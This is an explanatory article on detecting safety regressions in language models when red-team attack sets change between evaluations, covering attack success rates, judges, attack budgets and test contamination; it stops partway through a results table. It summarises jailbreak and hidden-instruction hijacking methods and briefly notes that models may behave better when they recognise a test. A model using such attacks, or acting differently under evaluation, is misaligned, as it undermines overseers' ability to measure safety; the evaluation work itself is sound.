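# Detecting safety regressions when the attack set changes at every evaluation

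## Why can a safety score change when the model has not?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points before someone hostile does. The term comes from military exercises and reached artificial intelligence through computer security. In its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". To attack a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, testers mostly send it text meant to make it do something its developer does not want, then examine its output.

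Red teaming used to produce mainly a list of failures. Increasingly, it also produces a percentage of attacks that succeed, which teams use to decide whether a new version of a model is safer than the last one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. For example, if a team generates new attacks for every evaluation, the percentage can change even though the model has not.

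Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for visitors and instructs it to keep the answer to the day's quiz secret. The *target model* is the language model together with the museum's standing instructions to it (the system prompt) and any filters around it. Getting the quiz answer out of it is a *goal*. In one attack on that goal, the writer claims to be the quiz organiser, who has mislaid the answer sheet and needs the answer before the doors open. Another attack asks indirectly, by requesting a short poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the answer. The two wordings have almost nothing in common, and the chatbot may well refuse one and comply with the other.

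People can write such attacks by hand, but a second language model can produce thousands of them. For the May 2025 system card (a published safety report) of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used jailbreaks written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The *attack generator* is the person or machine that produces the attacks. A *generation run* is one execution of the generator, and the prompts it produces are an *attack set*.

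A *judge* then decides which attacks worked. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (does the reply contain the quiz answer?) or another language model with written criteria. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes, or sometimes the share of goals that at least one attack achieved. The way successes are counted can change the score even when the model and the attacks stay the same. In one jailbreak test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported 18.21% when it counted a request as a success for the attacker if any one technique worked, and 7.14% when it averaged the three most successful techniques for each request.

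### What a regression test takes for granted

Software engineers have long used regression testing to check a new version of a program against the previous one. A programmer who rewrites the code for calculating postage may break the code for discounts without noticing, so the team keeps a collection of tests, each with a set input and an expected output, and runs them all again after every change. Kapfhammer (2010) writes in *Regression testing* that the purpose is to build confidence that the program is correct and to find defects that the modifications introduced. The testing company imbus, in its glossary entry *regression testing*, quotes an international standard that also covers changes to the environment in which the software runs. For a chatbot, that would include a new filter.

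If a program passed a test yesterday and fails the identical test today, the cause must lie in the program or its environment. This inference doesn't hold if the test has changed. If a postage test expects £4 on Monday and £5 on Tuesday, an unchanged program that passes on Monday will fail on Tuesday, even though nothing is wrong with it.

With language models, one failed test no longer proves a fault, even when the tests stay the same. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, ran two fixed collections of online comments and discussions through five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family to see how well each identified the toxic ones. From one model to another, 10.9% of the answers went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one formerly correct answer went wrong. Ma and colleagues proposed scoring groups of similar inputs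 and raising an alarm only when a group's score changes by more than a set threshold. The models they tested are long obsolete, but a regression in a language model is still a shift in a rate. A *safety regression* therefore means that a new version is less safe than the old one under the same threat. Ma and colleagues could measure such shifts because they gave every model the same comments and discussions.

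### March and April

Suppose a team tests version A of its chatbot in March. An attack generator writes 500 prompts, the team sends each one once, and 60 succeed, a rate of 12%. In April the team tests version B with 500 new prompts from the same generator, and 90 succeed, a rate of 18%. The team can't tell from these rates alone whether the chatbot has become less safe, because the prompts changed along with the version.

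An automatic check might well treat it that way. *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, a guide from the red-teaming software maker Promptfoo, includes a sample script that blocks a release when the attack success rate exceeds 15%. That script would block version B but not version A.

But the model and the attacks both changed between March and April, and the team has a single difference of six points with which to account for both. What it lacks is any idea of how version A would have fared in April. If 90 of the April prompts would have succeeded against version A too, then the attacks got stronger and B is, on this evidence, as safe as A. If only 60 would have, the whole rise belongs to B. And if 120 would have, B is the *safer* model in spite of its worse score. The invented totals fit every one of these stories equally well. A bigger sample would not help either: with 50,000 prompts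 a month the team would know both rates far more precisely and be no nearer to an answer. (Running both versions on both months' attacks, a crossed comparison, would supply the missing figure.)

The error can also hide a real regression, which is probably worse, since nobody investigates a score that hasn't changed. In the invented April example, suppose version B really is less safe than version A, but the model that writes the attacks has been updated and now refuses to write the nastier ones. Version B therefore faces weaker attacks, and 60 of the 500 succeed. The team sees 12% both times and releases a regression. Promptfoo warns its users about both mistakes, saying that regenerating the tests introduces variation that can "mask or simulate drift", where drift means a change in the model's behaviour over time.

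### How far a score can move by itself

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an extreme case. In this work, published in January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks hid instructions in the files and messages the agents read. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo, a public test kit, succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks its developers had not worked with.

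That is a seventy-point difference with no change in the model. A team that had tested the predecessor with the old attacks and this version with the new ones could easily have recorded a large drop in safety, even though this version was much more robust than its predecessor when both faced the old attacks. Experts tailored the new attacks to one model, so a routine monthly regeneration of the attack set should change a score much less.

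Routine upkeep of a test does move scores, though, and the differences between versions are often small too. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of requests that plainly broke its usage policy. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 97.27% for the same model. Between the two tests, Anthropic had replaced a small part of the prompts, added policy areas, and switched from several languages to English only. The failure rate rose from 1.57% to 2.73%, an increase of nearly three quarters.

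Anthropic also ran its new model, Claude Opus 4.1, on the August test, where it scored 98.76%, 1.49 points above the old model. Using the old model's score from the May document instead would have given a lead of 0.33 points, about the margin of error on either figure. For another test in the addendum, in which a model generates the scenarios, Anthropic says that absolute scores "should not be relied upon" and that only relative scores should reflect real differences.

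A worse score can also mean that the model has become less safe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, using a generator that evolved attacks separately against each one. The attack success rate rose from 19.0% for Gemma 2 to 33.7% for Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% for Gemma 4. Since each model faced its own attacks, these figures alone can't show whether the models or the attacks caused the changes, as in the March and April example. But the experiment also used 400 unaltered prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the success rate on these rose from 5.2% to 11.3%, then fell to 4.6%. Each model had only one run on these prompts, but the results followed the same pattern, so it seems that Gemma 3 really was less safe than Gemma 2.

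### What else moves the score

Attacks are also not the only part of the test that can change between two evaluations.

- The judge may be a different one, or may be more lenient with one model's replies than with another's: Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 24% across models.
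- The attack budget, meaning the attempts, turns or computing allowed for each goal, may have grown: when CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.
- Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into a reply, and Chouldechova and colleagues found with two Llama 2 models that more randomness mostly left the success rate of a single attempt near 20% but raised the chance that at least one of 49 attempts would succeed.
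- The system prompt can matter a great deal, and in a surprising direction: in a test by Beyer and colleagues, one attack method reached 77% against a small Llama model with its system message in place and 47% without it.
- Chance alone does a lot in small samples, and by Beyer and colleagues' calculation 75 successes in 150 attacks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

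The system prompt only partly belongs in this list, because it is part of the target model as defined above. If a developer edits it and more attacks succeed, users face a real regression, even though the underlying language model has not changed.

### Comparable or current

One remedy is to generate the 500 prompts once and run the same ones every month, as software engineers do with their tests. Promptfoo recommends this for tracking change, and such a *fixed set* does make March and April comparable. But the set becomes less useful over time as attackers find new methods, developers train their models against the known ones, and test prompts end up in training data. OpenAI explains in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it introduced harder tests, based on difficult conversations with real users, because its earlier standard set was approaching saturation, the point at which nearly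 all models do so well that a test no longer separates them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off, noting that fixed collections help comparability but red teaming also has to discover new failures.

That is the appeal of a *regenerated set*, which the team produces anew for each evaluation. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) likens a good security benchmark to a consumer price index. The benchmark's tasks change with the systems in use, just as statisticians revise the index's basket of goods when people buy different things. The comparison also shows the drawback. If the basket holds bread in March and champagne in April, the bill rises even if no price has, and a safety score can likewise change when only the attacks have. Google DeepMind accepts this drawback openly,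 warning in the model cards for two 2026 releases, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that after changes to the test queries and automated scoring, the safety results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

A team that keeps the same attacks can compare scores over time, but the attacks go stale, and replacing them breaks the comparison. Promptfoo suggests running the existing tests every day and regenerating them weekly or monthly. This works well enough between regenerations, but scores from before and after a regeneration are not comparable. If a new model version arrives on the same day as a regeneration, the team again cannot tell whether the difference between 12% and 18% comes from the model or the attacks.

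## When can two attack success rates be compared?

In March, 60 of the invented team's 500 prompts succeeded. This 12% success rate covers only those prompts, and real attackers are unlikely to send any of them word for word. The team cares about the rate only because it hopes the rate would be similar for attacks it didn't try.

Chouldechova and colleagues start from this gap, which they describe with two terms from statistics. The number a test produces is an *estimate*, and the quantity the tester wants to know is the *estimand*. In a poll of a thousand voters, the share who support a candidate is the estimate, and the share among all voters is the estimand. A team that calls version B less safe than version A is making a claim about two estimands, with the two success rates as its evidence. The team has to know what each rate estimates before it asks whether 18% is really more than 12%.

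Their analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If both figures are for survival after three years, the new treatment looks promising, though side effects and cost also matter. If the 65% is for two years and the 40% for three, the comparison is worthless, and recruiting more patients would not fix it. Reasonable medical researchers would not make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that its equivalent is common in published jailbreak research.

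### What the rate is a rate of

To say what an attack success rate estimates, a team needs a *threat model*, which as defined here has three parts. The *success criteria* define which outputs count as a failure of the target model. The *goal distribution* describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The *conditions* cover how the attack proceeds, including the number of tries, the available computing power and what the attacker knows about the target. For the museum's chatbot, a success might be any reply that reveals today's quiz answer, openly or hidden in a poem, and the conditions might be those of an ordinary visitor who can send five messages. Once the team also chooses a rule for combining individual outcomes into one number, the estimand is the probability of success, counted by that rule, for a goal drawn from the goal distribution.

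Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim the team wants to make. Comparing two-year with three-year survival does not meet this requirement. *Measurement validity* means that each test measures the estimand it is meant to measure. A hospital that listed some dead patients as living would not meet this second requirement, even if the follow-up periods matched. In red teaming, measurements are less valid when the goals in the attack set are a poor sample of the goals that matter, or when the judge misapplies the success criteria.

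Two tests can meet both requirements without being identical. Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee that the requirements are met, because a developer may have trained the new version on the test prompts between runs. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, which takes different prompts in English and French but a single definition of toxic speech. Similarly, a team that regenerates its attacks changes the prompts and hopes to keep measuring the same thing.

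### One try or 392

The most visible errors in published comparisons come from differences in the number of tries. If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For an attack that works 1% of the time, Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* lists this chance as 9.6% for ten tries, 39.5% for fifty and 98% for 392.

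Chouldechova and colleagues use as their main case an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts it over 500 steps, and the experimenters then took a single reply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. It collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The attack success rates were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but they don't show which method is better, because one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given Greedy Coordinate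 Gradient 392 of its 500 intermediate strings to try.

They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unmodified, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single unmodified try, 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges differed, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. The models also date from 2023, so these figures don't show how today's chatbots would do. But counting a request as a success if any of many tries works raises the success rate for any model whose replies vary.

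It applies to newer ones too, with a complication. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material the model would read. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The formula overshoots because it holds for a single goal with a fixed chance of success, and 4.7% is an average. If some attacks have a good chance and others almost none, most successes come early and further attempts add few.

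The number of tries per goal can change which of two model versions looks safer. Suppose attacks on version A succeed 5% of the time on every goal, while attacks on version B always succeed on one goal in ten and never on the others. (These figures are invented, and separate from the March and April ones.) With one try per goal, A scores 5% and B 10%, so A looks safer. With fifty tries, A scores 92% and B still 10%, so B looks safer. Which result matters depends on whether real attackers get one try or fifty.

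Researchers have seen such reversals between attack methods. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. In their model, the chance of success varies from goal to goal, and the share of goals with a very small chance governs how fast the success rate climbs. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on Vicuna, a small older model. Repeatedly rewriting the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for wrapping it in a science-fiction story. When both methods were limited to five replies per goal, the rewriting method's rate fell to 16% and the story's rose to 66%. The new set-up also cut the rewriting method from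 five parallel searches to one, so the number of tries can't explain the whole change, and nobody repeated the runs.

### Per prompt or per goal

Even when the number of tries is fixed, the same results can give different attack success rates, depending on how successes are counted. Suppose the invented team's 500 prompts cover 100 goals, with five wordings for each. The 60 successes in March might fall on 45 different goals, and the 90 successes in April on only 30. The rate then rises from 12% to 18% if the team counts successful prompts, but falls from 45% to 30% if it counts goals for which at least one prompt worked. Both counts are correct, but a team that switched between them from March to April could report a rise from 12% to 30% or a fall from 45% to 18%.

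A third rule reports the success rate of the single best attack template across all goals. If three templates each work on a different third of the goals, this rate is 33%, although an attacker who tries all three succeeds on every goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" used both for this rate and for the share of goals on which at least one template works, so even a stated rule may need checking. Rules can also be stricter than usual. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tightens the threshold an attack prompt has to pass in repeated testing, and notes that the rate can then drop sharply although the attack is no weaker, because prompts that had worked once by luck no longer count.

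Some tools stop attacking a goal after the first success. This doesn't affect the share of goals achieved, since a goal counts as achieved after one success, but it changes the share of prompts that succeed, because the team never sends the remaining prompts for that goal.

Other conditions can matter as much as the attack budget, so a single success rate for a model means very little without them. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that a hidden-instruction attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With the safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

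### Which goals, and what counts as success

Another problem is that many of the 160 requests in the rerun aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, drawing on the usage policies of large AI companies. For political activities, they reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two.

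Most of the ten requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails, without naming a candidate or an issue. In the example replies, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. It answered a request for social media posts promoting a campaign by asking for more details. A judge that counts anything short of a refusal as a success would score that reply as a successful attack. The very high rates therefore reflect the requests more than the models. The 31% and 83% rates for unmodified requests are probably partly due to the same flaw.

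A team that uses an attack generator risks letting the mix of goals drift. Suppose the museum team's generator writes prompts that seek either the quiz answer or the staff's private phone numbers, and that the first kind succeeds 24% of the time and the second never does. With 250 prompts of each kind, 60 succeed. With 375 for the quiz answer and 125 for the phone numbers, 90 succeed. These are the March and April totals, so one unchanged chatbot could have produced both. Goals also differ in how much they matter. CAISI's average of 57% on its hijacking tasks covered both sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

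The success criteria can shift just as quietly, partly because testers often don't write them down. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one over from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. Wan and colleagues then ran eight common judges over the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 as the more vulnerable model and another rated Llama 3 so, while a human annotator found little difference. (Chance could explain the gap that put Llama 2 behind.)

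Judges sometimes disagree because one has made an error, which is a separate problem, and sometimes because they define success differently. Asked for fake news, a model may write an obvious joke about a car that runs on pizza. A judge that only looks for refusals counts the joke as a success for the attacker, while a person might consider it harmless. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into rarely used languages and measured a success rate of 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted. The rate was 2.7% when a reply had to be specific and convincing. Of 50 replies checked, 31 only translated the request back into English.

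### March and April again

Chouldechova and colleagues write mainly about comparisons between published methods and models, but their framework also applies to one team testing its own chatbot every month. The March and April rates are evidence about the two versions only if the team holds the following constant.

| What must match | How it can slip |
|---|---|
| Goal distribution | The generator invents its own goals, and April's happen to be easier |
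| Attack budget | An update to the testing tool raises the default number of retries |
| Counting rule | The team reports prompts in March and goals in April |
| Access | The generator saw version A's replies in March but works blind in April |
| Success criteria | "Did not refuse" becomes "gave the quiz answer" |

When attacks adapt to the target's answers, the comparison is fair if the same procedure adapts afresh to each version, even though the two versions then face entirely different prompts. If the team instead develops attacks against version A and reuses them unchanged on version B, B will tend to look safer than it is, because the attacks were fitted to A. Sampling settings count as part of the target model if users get the same settings. If the team changes them only for the test, they must match across the two evaluations.

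The wording of the attacks can differ completely, as long as both attack sets are drawn from the same stated process, much as two opinion polls can question different people chosen in the same way. The description of that process must specify more than the name of a tool. It must include the model that writes the attacks and its version, its instructions, the source of the goals, the techniques it may use, and any filter that discards weak prompts. If all of these are the same in March and April, the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity for two versions of the chatbot, and any difference between them comes from the change of version, chance, or both.

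The two rates are not directly comparable if the attack generator has changed. The March rate then estimates how often the old generator's attacks succeed against version A, and the April rate estimates how often the new generator's attacks succeed against version B. These are different quantities, like two-year and three-year survival rates, so a larger sample doesn't make them comparable.

If the changed generator follows what real attackers do, and April's attacks are stronger because attackers have improved, then a rise from 12% to 18% may mean that the museum faces more risk in April than in March. That could be a good reason to act, but the rise isn't evidence that version B is worse than version A. A comparison can be coherent for one of these claims and incoherent for the other.

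### When no rate is needed

Many red teamers would say that all this misses the purpose of their work, which is to find failures so that someone can fix them. If an April prompt reliably gets the quiz answer out of version B, the museum has a problem whether the overall rate is 18% or 2%, and the best generator for finding such prompts is one that keeps changing. Chouldechova and colleagues agree. They describe such red teaming as a kind of existence proof and direct their argument at cases where someone wants to compare the rates.

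Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, partly supports the red teamers, arguing that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can produce a certain harmful output. When such outputs are rare, a clean test is almost no evidence that it can't. If a procedure raises a false alarm one time in fifty, a finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by fifty. But a failure in version B does not establish a regression, because version A may fail on the same prompt. If replies vary, checking this requires trying the prompt repeatedly on both versions and comparing their failure rates.

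Finding failures and comparing versions also call for different attack generators. In another of Kaur's illustrations, an attack procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rather than unsafe increase ninefold. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds is at least as good at producing failures, but its results don't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If a team improves its generator until almost every attack succeeds, it will find many failures to fix but have little ability to tell version A from version B.

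A release rule with a threshold such as 15% relies on an attack success rate, even if the team hasn't defined what that rate estimates. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, a workshop paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), gives these teams the plainest advice. It concludes that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". That seems right as a warning against comparing a March score with an April score, since so much can change unnoticed in a month.

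The 2024 sentence is too strong if the team can still run the old model and sends the April prompts to both versions, with the same budget, counting rule and success criteria. This comparison doesn't use the March score of 12%. Both rates refer to one threat model, so a difference between them is direct evidence about the two versions, at least for April's attacks. The 2024 sentence also advises against comparing systems in general, but this comparison meets the later paper's condition of coherence. The team still needs to check validity, because a judge can make more mistakes on one version's replies than on the other's.

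## Why not use the same attacks every time?

The simplest way to hold the attacks constant is to send the same 500 March prompts to every later version of the chatbot. Suppose the invented team does this in April, and 75 of the prompts succeed against version B, up from 60 against version A. Stronger attacks can't explain the rise, because both versions received the same prompts. The team can also compare the results prompt by prompt, which it couldn't do with two different attack sets. It might find that 25 prompts failed on A but work on B, and that ten worked on A but now fail. The developers could start by investigating those 25.

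A fixed set takes little work to repeat, since nobody has to run the attack generator or check its output. It can also show whether an old failure has come back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests that do this by checking the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. One try per jailbreak is rarely enough, since a jailbreak that works 20% of the time still has about a one in three chance of failing five tries in a row.

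Reusing the same attacks does catch real regressions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of known jailbreaks adapted from StrongReject, a public test. OpenAI examined the errors and found that some were the automated grader's mistakes, while the rest appeared to be a regression on requests for illicit help.

### How a fixed set goes stale

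Once a team publishes its prompts, they can end up in pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. This is one form of *contamination*, which means that test prompts, or close variants of them, have influenced the training or selection of the model under test. When a maths test leaks, the answers leak with the questions, but a harmful request has no answer key, and what a model learns from it probably depends on the surrounding text. A research paper may print the prompt beside a refusal, while a forum post may print it beside a harmful reply. Leaked prompts could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and could either hide a regression or create the appearance of one.

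Safety training can expose a model to the test prompts more directly. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with good responses. If those requests include the test prompts or near copies, the model will look safer than it is. OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.2 tests of resistance to hidden instructions in emails and tool outputs came from the same data as the training examples. The new models passed nearly all of them. OpenAI warns in the system card that such tests "overrepresent robustness" because they contain only known attacks. A later version could become weaker against every other kind of hidden instruction and still get a nearly perfect score.

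A developer can also patch a single attack. If the museum's team hears about the poem whose first letters spell the quiz answer, it can add a line to the system prompt forbidding such poems. Every prompt of that kind in the fixed set then fails, while a request for a poem whose *last* letters spell the answer works as well as before. The lower attack success rate is accurate for the attacks in the set but understates how well other attacks work. The patch can also hide a regression. If it stops 30 of the 60 successful prompts and a new weakness lets 30 others succeed, the total is still 60.

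The score can mislead even if nobody trains on the prompts or patches anything. During training, a developer saves intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the lowest attack success rate. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 12%. On 500 prompts their scores will scatter by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average just under 10%. If the true rate has risen to 14%, the lowest will average about 11.6%, and a team comparing it with March's 12% will see no regression. (This calculation treats the ten results as independent. Checkpoints of one model resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller.)

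A fixed attack set can also become saturated, meaning that models resist nearly every attack in it. The scores may still be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 responded safely to between 99.5% and 99.9% of jailbreak prompts in four categories, and its predecessor o3 to between 98.5% and 99.5%. Such a set would still detect a large drop in safety, but it would miss a version that had become weaker only against attacks harder than any in the set.

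By December 2025, OpenAI had removed the StrongReject examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This spreads the scores out again, but it also changes the scale. If 300 of the invented team's 500 prompts never work on any version, removing them raises the success rate for the same 60 successes from 12% to 30%. The discarded prompts are also the ones that would show a new version failing to resist attacks that every earlier version resisted.

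Saturation is common even among recent benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports on a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. The study covered general benchmarks, so the figures for safety tests may differ.

An attack set can also favour new models because it was built to defeat old ones. Suppose the invented team keeps only the 60 of its 500 prompts that beat version A. Version C is exactly as safe as A, in that 60 of the original 500 would also beat it, but the team kept only 20 of those. On the smaller set, the attack success rate falls from 100% for A to 33% for C, and the 40 prompts that beat only C are no longer tested. Even a version with a real regression could score much better than A.

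OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models wrote the fixed jailbreak set, so the card calls the lower scores of two earlier models "expected". Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which tests whether Astra had only learned the habits of its training attackers. But the attackers had still targeted Astra's predecessors. Another test in the card gives better evidence, because the attackers adjusted their strategy to each model's replies and Astra still did better than the earlier models.

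Finally, a model may recognise a familiar test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, note that developers can train a system to spot the marks of a jailbreak and refuse even when the request inside is harmless. Their benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a model each harmful request plainly and then wrapped in various jailbreaks. Three of the eight models tested gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had recognised the jailbreaks, whether they had failed to understand the disguised requests, or whether the judge had misread disguised replies.

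A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its alignment tests for Astra. Either kind of recognition would make a model look safer than it is and hide a regression that appears only when attackers use unfamiliar formats. Direct measurements of this effect on scores for well-known jailbreak prompts are hard to find.

All these problems except leaked pretraining text tend to improve a newer model's score. So if version B does worse than version A on a fixed test, it is probably less safe against the attacks in the set, provided the judge scored both alike. If B does equally well or better, the team learns much less.

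### How to tell whether a model has seen the test

The most informative check is a *matched fresh set*. The tester writes new prompts with the same goals, techniques and style as the public ones and keeps them unpublished. The tester then runs both sets on a model that is older than the public prompts and so can't have trained on them. If the two sets are equally hard for that model, but a newer model does much better on the public set than on the fresh one, the likely reason is exposure to the public prompts.

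Published comparisons of public and new safety prompts are rarely this well matched. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen messages for a chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The smallest gap for any model was 6.5 percentage points.

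Contamination would produce gaps like these, but Young acknowledges that it isn't proven. The new prompts mostly put their requests in a professional setting, while many of the public ones are blunt. One of the new prompts asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many people would want a guardrail to allow. The public prompts weren't all easy, since the ten models together misjudged 56.9% of a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, even though developers had had years to train on them.

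The two sets also contained different shares of harmless messages, which most of the guardrails nearly always allowed. There were about 500 among the public prompts and ten among the new ones. For Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, this difference accounts for almost all of the reported 26-point gap, since Young's totals imply a gap of only about three points on the harmful prompts. For Qwen3Guard, the gap on the harmful prompts is still about 60 points, so the different shares can't explain it.

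A paraphrase test takes less effort. The tester rewords each prompt without changing the request and checks whether refusals drop, since a model that has memorised the wording should miss the same request in other words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that the median refusal rate across the models tested was 94% on harmful prompts from public collections and 65% on reworded prompts.

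Memorisation could explain that drop, but so could a tendency to react to alarming words in any prompt. A tester could distinguish the two by also rewording a batch of prompts that were never published. If refusals fall just as much on those, exposure to the test isn't the reason.

Rewording test items doesn't always change a failure rate much. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of errors that chatbots make when they store information about their users, includes a paraphrase check on 50 items. In one of its two parts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, changes of one item and four items.

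In a *date split*, the tester compares a model's results on prompts published before its release with its results on prompts published after it. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme result for protectai-v2, a detector of attack prompts. On a test that overlapped with public data, the detector got a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On 200 prompts from the public collection JailbreakBench, which *GuardNet* treats as newer than the detector, it scored zero because it caught no attacks.

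But JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, and a detector built to notice injected instructions might ignore them whether they are old or new. Whether a prompt is fresh also depends on which model is being tested. Young counted JailbreakBench among the public prompts, and the guardrails in that study did better on it than on the other harmful prompts.

*Canary strings* can provide more direct proof. The publisher of a test puts a unique random code in every file, asks developers not to train on any document that contains it, and later checks whether a model can complete the code. If it can, some file from the test was in its training data. A model that can't may still have trained on the prompts, because people copy them into papers and forum posts without the code, and a developer who trains on them deliberately has no reason to keep it.

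Capability benchmarks provide the clearest estimates of how much contamination inflates a score. Young cites software-engineering tests on which contamination raised results by a factor of four to five. For safety prompts, measurements from 2025 and 2026 show some very large gaps in results between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but they don't establish how much of each gap comes from exposure.

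### Did the old AIR-BENCH prompts go stale?

AIR-BENCH 2024 is a public collection of harmful requests, sorted into 314 narrow categories taken from government regulations and company policies. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) replaced all the requests and added 21 categories, such as the theft of a model's weights, from recent regulation.

Language models did most of the rewriting. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight candidate prompts for each category, taking on a randomly chosen persona to vary the phrasing. The larger GPT-5.4 pointed out faults such as unclear harmful intent or unnatural wording, and the smaller model revised the prompts once or twice. A filter deleted words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical". Five prompts per category were kept. The smaller model then wrote a second version of each that opened with an appeal to authority, and another model translated the prompts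 into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

Naphade's team ran 14 models on the old and new prompts in English, with the same judge for both. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0, so a higher average is safer. On average the models scored 0.06 lower on the new prompts. Two of the 14, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 on both sets only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Without them the average drop is 0.07. These are some of the other twelve:

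| Model | Change | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
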